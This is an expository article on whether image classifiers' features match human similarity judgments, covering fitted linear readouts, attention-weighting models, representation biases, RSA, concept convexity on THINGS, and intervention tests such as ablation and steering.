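Showing that a network's features contain the information needed to predict human similarity judgments proves little by itself, since the pixels also contain all the information in the photograph. The argument depends on the transform being linear, because a linear transform cannot carry out the nonlinear steps that turn pixels into a recognisable animal, so the network must have carried them out. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* adds that a classifier's last layer is also a linear transform. The study therefore treats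 the features as "the ingredients for a transformation that solves a problem", and predicting human similarity as another such problem.

Some distinctions are so simple that a linear readout can recover them from an untrained network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output properties of strings of ones and zeros. A linear readout could recover one of these properties, the value of a single input, with at least 98% accuracy before any training. Differences in colour or outline between kinds of object might also be recoverable from a network with random weights, which is another reason to compare fitted scores with those of an untrained network.

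Transfer to new data is stronger evidence of shared concepts. The transform fitted to THINGS also improved the match with other people's arrangements and ratings of other photographs, so the improvement cannot come only from memorised answers. Those who see only a fitted readout can reply that the transform carries over a human weighting of the features. A good weighting should work on new photographs of familiar kinds of object whether or not the network ever used it.

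Robert Nosofsky's account of attention gives a psychological reason to allow reweighting. In its simplest form, the distance between objects i and j is

dᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|,

where xᵢₖ is the position of object i on psychological dimension k and wₖ is the attention a person pays to that dimension. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so paying more attention to one dimension means paying less to the others. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as exp(−c·dᵢⱼ), where c sets how quickly.

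Suppose the two dimensions are animate and green, with the lizard at (1, 1), the dog at (1, 0) and the fern at (0, 1). With equal weights, the lizard is 0.5 away from both the dog and the fern. If a task raises the weight on animate to 0.8 and lowers the weight on green to 0.2, the distance to the dog falls to 0.2 and the distance to the fern rises to 0.8. With c = 2, the lizard's similarity is then 0.67 to the dog and 0.20 to the fern. These similarities differ only because the person's attention has shifted, and the person's concepts are the same.

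On this account, people's weights suit the task but the network's come from training on a different one, so there is no reason to compare the two before fitting the network's weights. Fitting them gives the network the equivalent of the instructions that people received.

Reweighting features is only partly analogous to human attention. Born and colleagues note that their model can reweight any direction in feature space, whereas human attention works only along predetermined axes. The full matrix M used to fit THINGS can also reweight any direction. Using a symmetric M amounts to choosing perpendicular axes and then weighting each one, and only the weighting resembles attention. For a network with 768 features, specifying M takes 295,296 numbers, of which only 768 are weights and the rest determine the axes.

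Defenders of the analogy can answer that a network's individual features need not line up with human dimensions, so researchers must find the right axes before weighting them. Researchers could test this by learning the axes from one set of human judgments, then holding them fixed and refitting only the weights for a different task. If the same axes still worked, the fit would look more like attention and less like a new readout for each task.

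### The case for a fitted readout

The weights are fitted to human similarity judgments, and they determine which objects end up close together. VGG-16's own similarities separate animals from cages and mesh less sharply than people do. If a fitted version separates them, it uses the network's features but gives this difference a weight learned from the human judgments.

Fitting can also hide real differences between networks. Avitan and Golan repeated their simulations with 30 networks and checked whether the best-scoring network had the same kind of training objective (class labels, images without labels, or images matched with text) as the network that had generated the artificial answers. This is easier than identifying the exact network, but even with 4.2 million training triplets, the objectives matched only 73.7% of the time. The training objective strongly affects how well unmodified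 networks match people, so a method that often misidentifies it is a poor guide to what a network learned.

But fitting does not remove all information about the original network. Avitan and Golan also measured how far each transform moved a network's similarities towards those of VICE, the model of human choices. The networks that predicted people's choices best after fitting, including a large vision transformer and a version of CLIP, were already closer to VICE before it. A network that needs only a small change is a better candidate for shared structure than one that needs a large one, even if both reach the same score.

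Features can also contain information that the classifier does not use. VGG has 4,096 features in its penultimate layer but only 1,000 logits, so the features can vary along at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any logit. A transform fitted to human answers can use these directions as easily as the others, and its score does not show which ones it used.

Training sometimes preserves information that the task does not need. The CIFAR-10 network, for example, kept airplanes and dogs apart after learning one label for both. But penalties on large weights tend to shrink variation that does not help with the task, so the unused directions may carry little information in practice. Researchers could check by splitting the features into the part that affects the logits and the part that does not, then fitting a transform to each.

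A network can make the same choices as people for different reasons, as Mahner and colleagues found with VGG-16. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* traces part of this problem to natural photographs, in which shape and texture are correlated, so a network that relies on one and a person who relies on the other will usually agree.

Two people can share a concept even if they apply it for different reasons. One may call a bat a mammal because it has fur, and the other because it suckles its young. The important test is whether a network and people still agree when the usual cues conflict, as in a photograph of a toy dog made of leaves. The THINGS photographs contain few such conflicts, so a network could score high on them by relying on a cue that tends to accompany the right answer.

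### How similarity and computation come apart

Both sides tend to assume a distinction that strongly affects the distances between features is important to the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this by training networks to compute several statistically independent properties of the same input, each with its own output, which made the properties equally important to the task.

In the simplest experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), networks learned to output two properties of a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one position, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other positions was odd or even. The networks output both with perfect accuracy on new inputs. Yet in the penultimate layer of one network, the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

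With those shares, the easy property contributes about ten times as much as the hard one to the dot product of two inputs. Two inputs therefore look similar if they share only the easy property and dissimilar if they share only the hard one. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy property, but did not show the hard property.

The easy property explained more variance partly because the networks learned it first. Training them on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another reason is that a network can compute a complicated property in several ways, which spreads the property's variance over more directions. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

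The property that a network learned most easily did not always account for the most variance in its representations. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. Simple convolutional networks and ResNets both learned colour most easily, but shape accounted for the most variance in the ResNets, while colour did in the simpler networks. When the images contained three objects, these biases nearly disappeared by the penultimate layer. So one cannot correct for the bias in a particular image classifier by assuming that its simple features are too strong.

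These biases can make RSA results very misleading. Two networks that had both learned to report odd-or-even properties could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that had learned only simple properties. Cosine and Euclidean distances gave similar results.

The findings make both poor and good untransformed matches harder to interpret. When the match is poor, the network may only be giving little variance to a distinction it uses heavily. A transform that amplifies the distinction then corrects a misleading picture of the network. A good match may only mean that people and the network both give a lot of weight to the simplest properties of the images, which Lampinen and colleagues (2025) offer as one explanation of why different systems so often have similar representations. The more optimistic explanation is that efficient learning leaves few good ways to represent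 the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* favours the idea of a shared geometry and cites studies of children's concepts, brain recordings and odour perception, but many systems would also agree if simple properties dominated them all.

The bias may be milder in real classifiers than in these experiments. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues on ResNets trained on ImageNet, where simpler features also tended to matter more for the classifier's decisions, but complex features still played a part.

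Braun and colleagues worked out mathematically when representational similarity follows function in two-layer linear networks. They took networks on random walks through weights that all solve the same task perfectly. Without further constraints, the RSA correlation between two networks varied unpredictably during the walk, even when both computed the same function.

The correlation became stable only under constraints that allow just one similarity matrix, such as the small weights mentioned earlier. Another such constraint minimises the size of the hidden representations and the readout weights. These two constraints produce different matrices, so two networks that compute the same function under different constraints still match imperfectly. In a task with hierarchically organised items, minimising the representations gave similarities that followed the hierarchy, while requiring small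 weights gave a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs.

Braun and colleagues fitted linear maps to predict one network's hidden features from another's. On average, the score was only slightly higher when the two networks computed the same function, and it depended mainly on which constraints they satisfied. This is another reason to doubt that a good linear fit identifies a shared computation, although the result does not carry over directly to the THINGS transforms because the test predicted features rather than similarity judgments.

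Resistance to noise in the weights forced a network into a task-related arrangement, but doing well on new inputs and resistance to noise in the inputs did not. Nonlinear networks can also perform a task with an arrangement unrelated to it. Braun and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until together they formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's answers on any of the training set. Ordinary training from small initial weights had produced a sensible arrangement, so arrangements like the elephants are possible but not typical.

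Comparisons with people are difficult because nobody knows which constraints shape human representations. If those constraints differ from the ones on a classifier, people and the classifier could treat animals in the same way and still have different similarity matrices.

### Convex regions as a separate test

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed another criterion: a concept is a convex region of a space in which objects are points. Anything between two members is therefore also a member. If a robin and an ostrich are both birds, so is everything between them in that space. Gärdenfors argued that convexity makes concepts easier to generalise and to communicate.

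Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, compared this criterion with odd-one-out accuracy. Testing for convexity directly would be uninformative, because 100 images in a space of 768 dimensions almost never have another image exactly between them. They used a version based on neighbours instead:

1. Take 100 images from each of the 27 broad THINGS categories, such as animals or food, which people had defined.
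2. Link each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the network's features.
3. Find the shortest chain of links between every two images of the same category.
4. Calculate the share of images along these chains that belong to that category, and average the shares.

A high score means one can move from any animal to any other through a series of neighbours that are nearly all animals. Computing the score requires human category labels but no fitting to similarity judgments.

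The team tested three kinds of vision transformer in two sizes. ViT had been trained to classify images, while BEiT and data2vec had been trained to fill in hidden parts of their input. The team then measured how two procedures affected the last layer. One applied a transform fitted to human odd-one-out choices. The other was fine-tuning, which here meant training the whole network further to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Changes are in percentage points.

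| Network | Odd-one-out accuracy | After transform | After fine-tuning | Convexity | After transform | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, base | 34.7% | +15.4 | +6.6 | 56.5% | +1.7 | +16.0 |
| ViT, large | 34.5% | +13.8 | +10.0 | 58.7% | −1.3 | +9.6 |
| BEiT, base | 37.0% | +13.1 | +1.3 | 20.5% | +5.0 | +44.3 |
| BEiT, large | 37.0% | +12.4 | −0.7 | 20.2% | +4.0 | +51.5 |
| data2vec, base | 41.2% | +13.6 | −7.4 | 40.2% | +3.6 | +26.1 |
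| data2vec, large | 41.8% | +13.6 | −6.4 | 57.7% | +5.7 | +14.1 |

Fine-tuning raised convexity by 27 points on average but left the average match with human similarity judgments almost unchanged. The transform raised the match by 14 points and convexity by 3. In networks already fine-tuned, it improved the match by about as much, but convexity mostly fell slightly.

Convexity depends on whether each category forms a coherent region, while odd-one-out accuracy depends largely on how the categories are arranged relative to one another. A network can group animals, food and vehicles into well-formed regions but place food next to vehicles, which would make its odd-one-out choices unlike people's.

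Both scores rose together in the first half of the networks, but they were strongly negatively correlated in the late layers of fine-tuned networks. Odd-one-out accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas later layers generally did best in the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had examined. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that their networks first build up human-like categories and then stop preserving the relations between them, because separating classes does not require it.

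Fine-tuning on 1,000 narrow classes made human-defined broad categories more coherent, although it used no human similarity data. These convexity results support the claim about organisation more than one would expect if a good fit reflected only a fitted readout. They do not show that the network uses this organisation, because a region can be perfectly convex along directions that the classifier ignores.

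### Testing use by intervention

To find out whether a classifier uses a distinction, researchers have to change its features and see whether its answers change. Suppose u is a direction of length 1 in the penultimate layer that separates animals from other objects. Removing it replaces the feature vector h with

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

If w_c and w_d are the rows of the last layer for classes c and d, the gap between their logits changes by

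−(h·u)(w_c − w_d)·u.

Removing a direction therefore has a large effect only if the image lies far along that direction and the classifier weights the direction differently for the two classes. In the three-feature classifier, removing the animate direction changes nothing, because its weight is zero for all three classes. If a classifier has only the animate and leafy features, removing the animate one changes the lizard's values from (1, 2) to (0, 2), the same as the fern's. The classifier can then no longer tell lizards from ferns, though it can still tell both from dogs.

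If a classifier uses the distinction between animals and other things, removing that distinction should make it mistake lizards for ferns more often, with less effect on how often it confuses lizards with other reptiles. Researchers could use the human similarity data to predict which confusions will increase, then check the prediction against the classifier's errors on new photographs.

A fall in accuracy after removing a human-aligned direction would not show that the direction has a special role, because removing any direction with a lot of variance is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat. The experiment needs control directions that carry as much variance but have little influence on human similarity. It should also compare the human-aligned direction with an untransformed direction from the network's own similarities.

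No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on a human-aligned direction in an image classifier. The closest is a test by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann on their small network with an easy and a hard property. For each property, they found a direction by subtracting the average features of inputs without it from the average features of inputs with it. They then added multiples of that direction to the network's features or subtracted them. Moving the features along the easy direction reversed the network's answer about the easy property for every input and changed none of its answers about the hard one. Moving them along the hard direction reversed every answer about the hard property and none about the easy one, except when the change was extremely large.

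Smaller changes were enough to reverse the answers about the hard property because it accounted for less of the variance. So a direction that contributed little to the similarities completely controlled one of the outputs. The same procedure would work for "animal" or any other human dimension. But an image classifier has no separate output for such a dimension, so researchers would have to measure the effect by looking at which classes the classifier confuses.

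*Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* tests whether VGG's features still support classification after being reweighted to match human similarity judgments. The team fitted positive weights to human ratings of animal photographs, applied them to the features, and trained a new classifier on 1,740 photographs of 19 kinds of animal. It scored 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the original features. A new classifier can largely undo a change of scale by adjusting its coefficients, so the loss probably came from features whose weights the fitting method had reduced to zero or nearly zero. If so, telling animals apart depends partly on features that are not needed to predict human similarity judgments. The experiment does not show whether VGG's own classifier uses the features that are needed to predict them.

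Methods for a more direct test already exist. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) removes visual cues at different depths inside image classifiers to study how long the classifiers keep using them. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applies activation patching and ablation to vision-language models shown objects in unexpected colours. Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another to test whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Ablation switches the component off to test whether it is necessary.

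*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies how language models represent whether an answer is correct, and its three methods would work well for testing human-aligned directions. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to see whether the output changes, with random directions as a control. A second method searches for the smallest set of directions that, when swapped between two examples, swaps the model's answers. Concept erasure removes a set of directions to test whether the model still works without them. If a classifier uses the animate directions, swapping only those between images of a lizard and a fern should make its errors on the lizard more plant-like.

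Removing the animate direction might change nothing because the classifier has the same information in other directions, which is why *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* disables components in groups as well as singly. A strong push along the direction might change the answers only because it overwhelms other features that normally decide them. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) also warn that researchers usually test the directions that stand out in the features. Using human judgments to find a direction avoids part of that bias, but would still miss anything the classifier uses and people do not.
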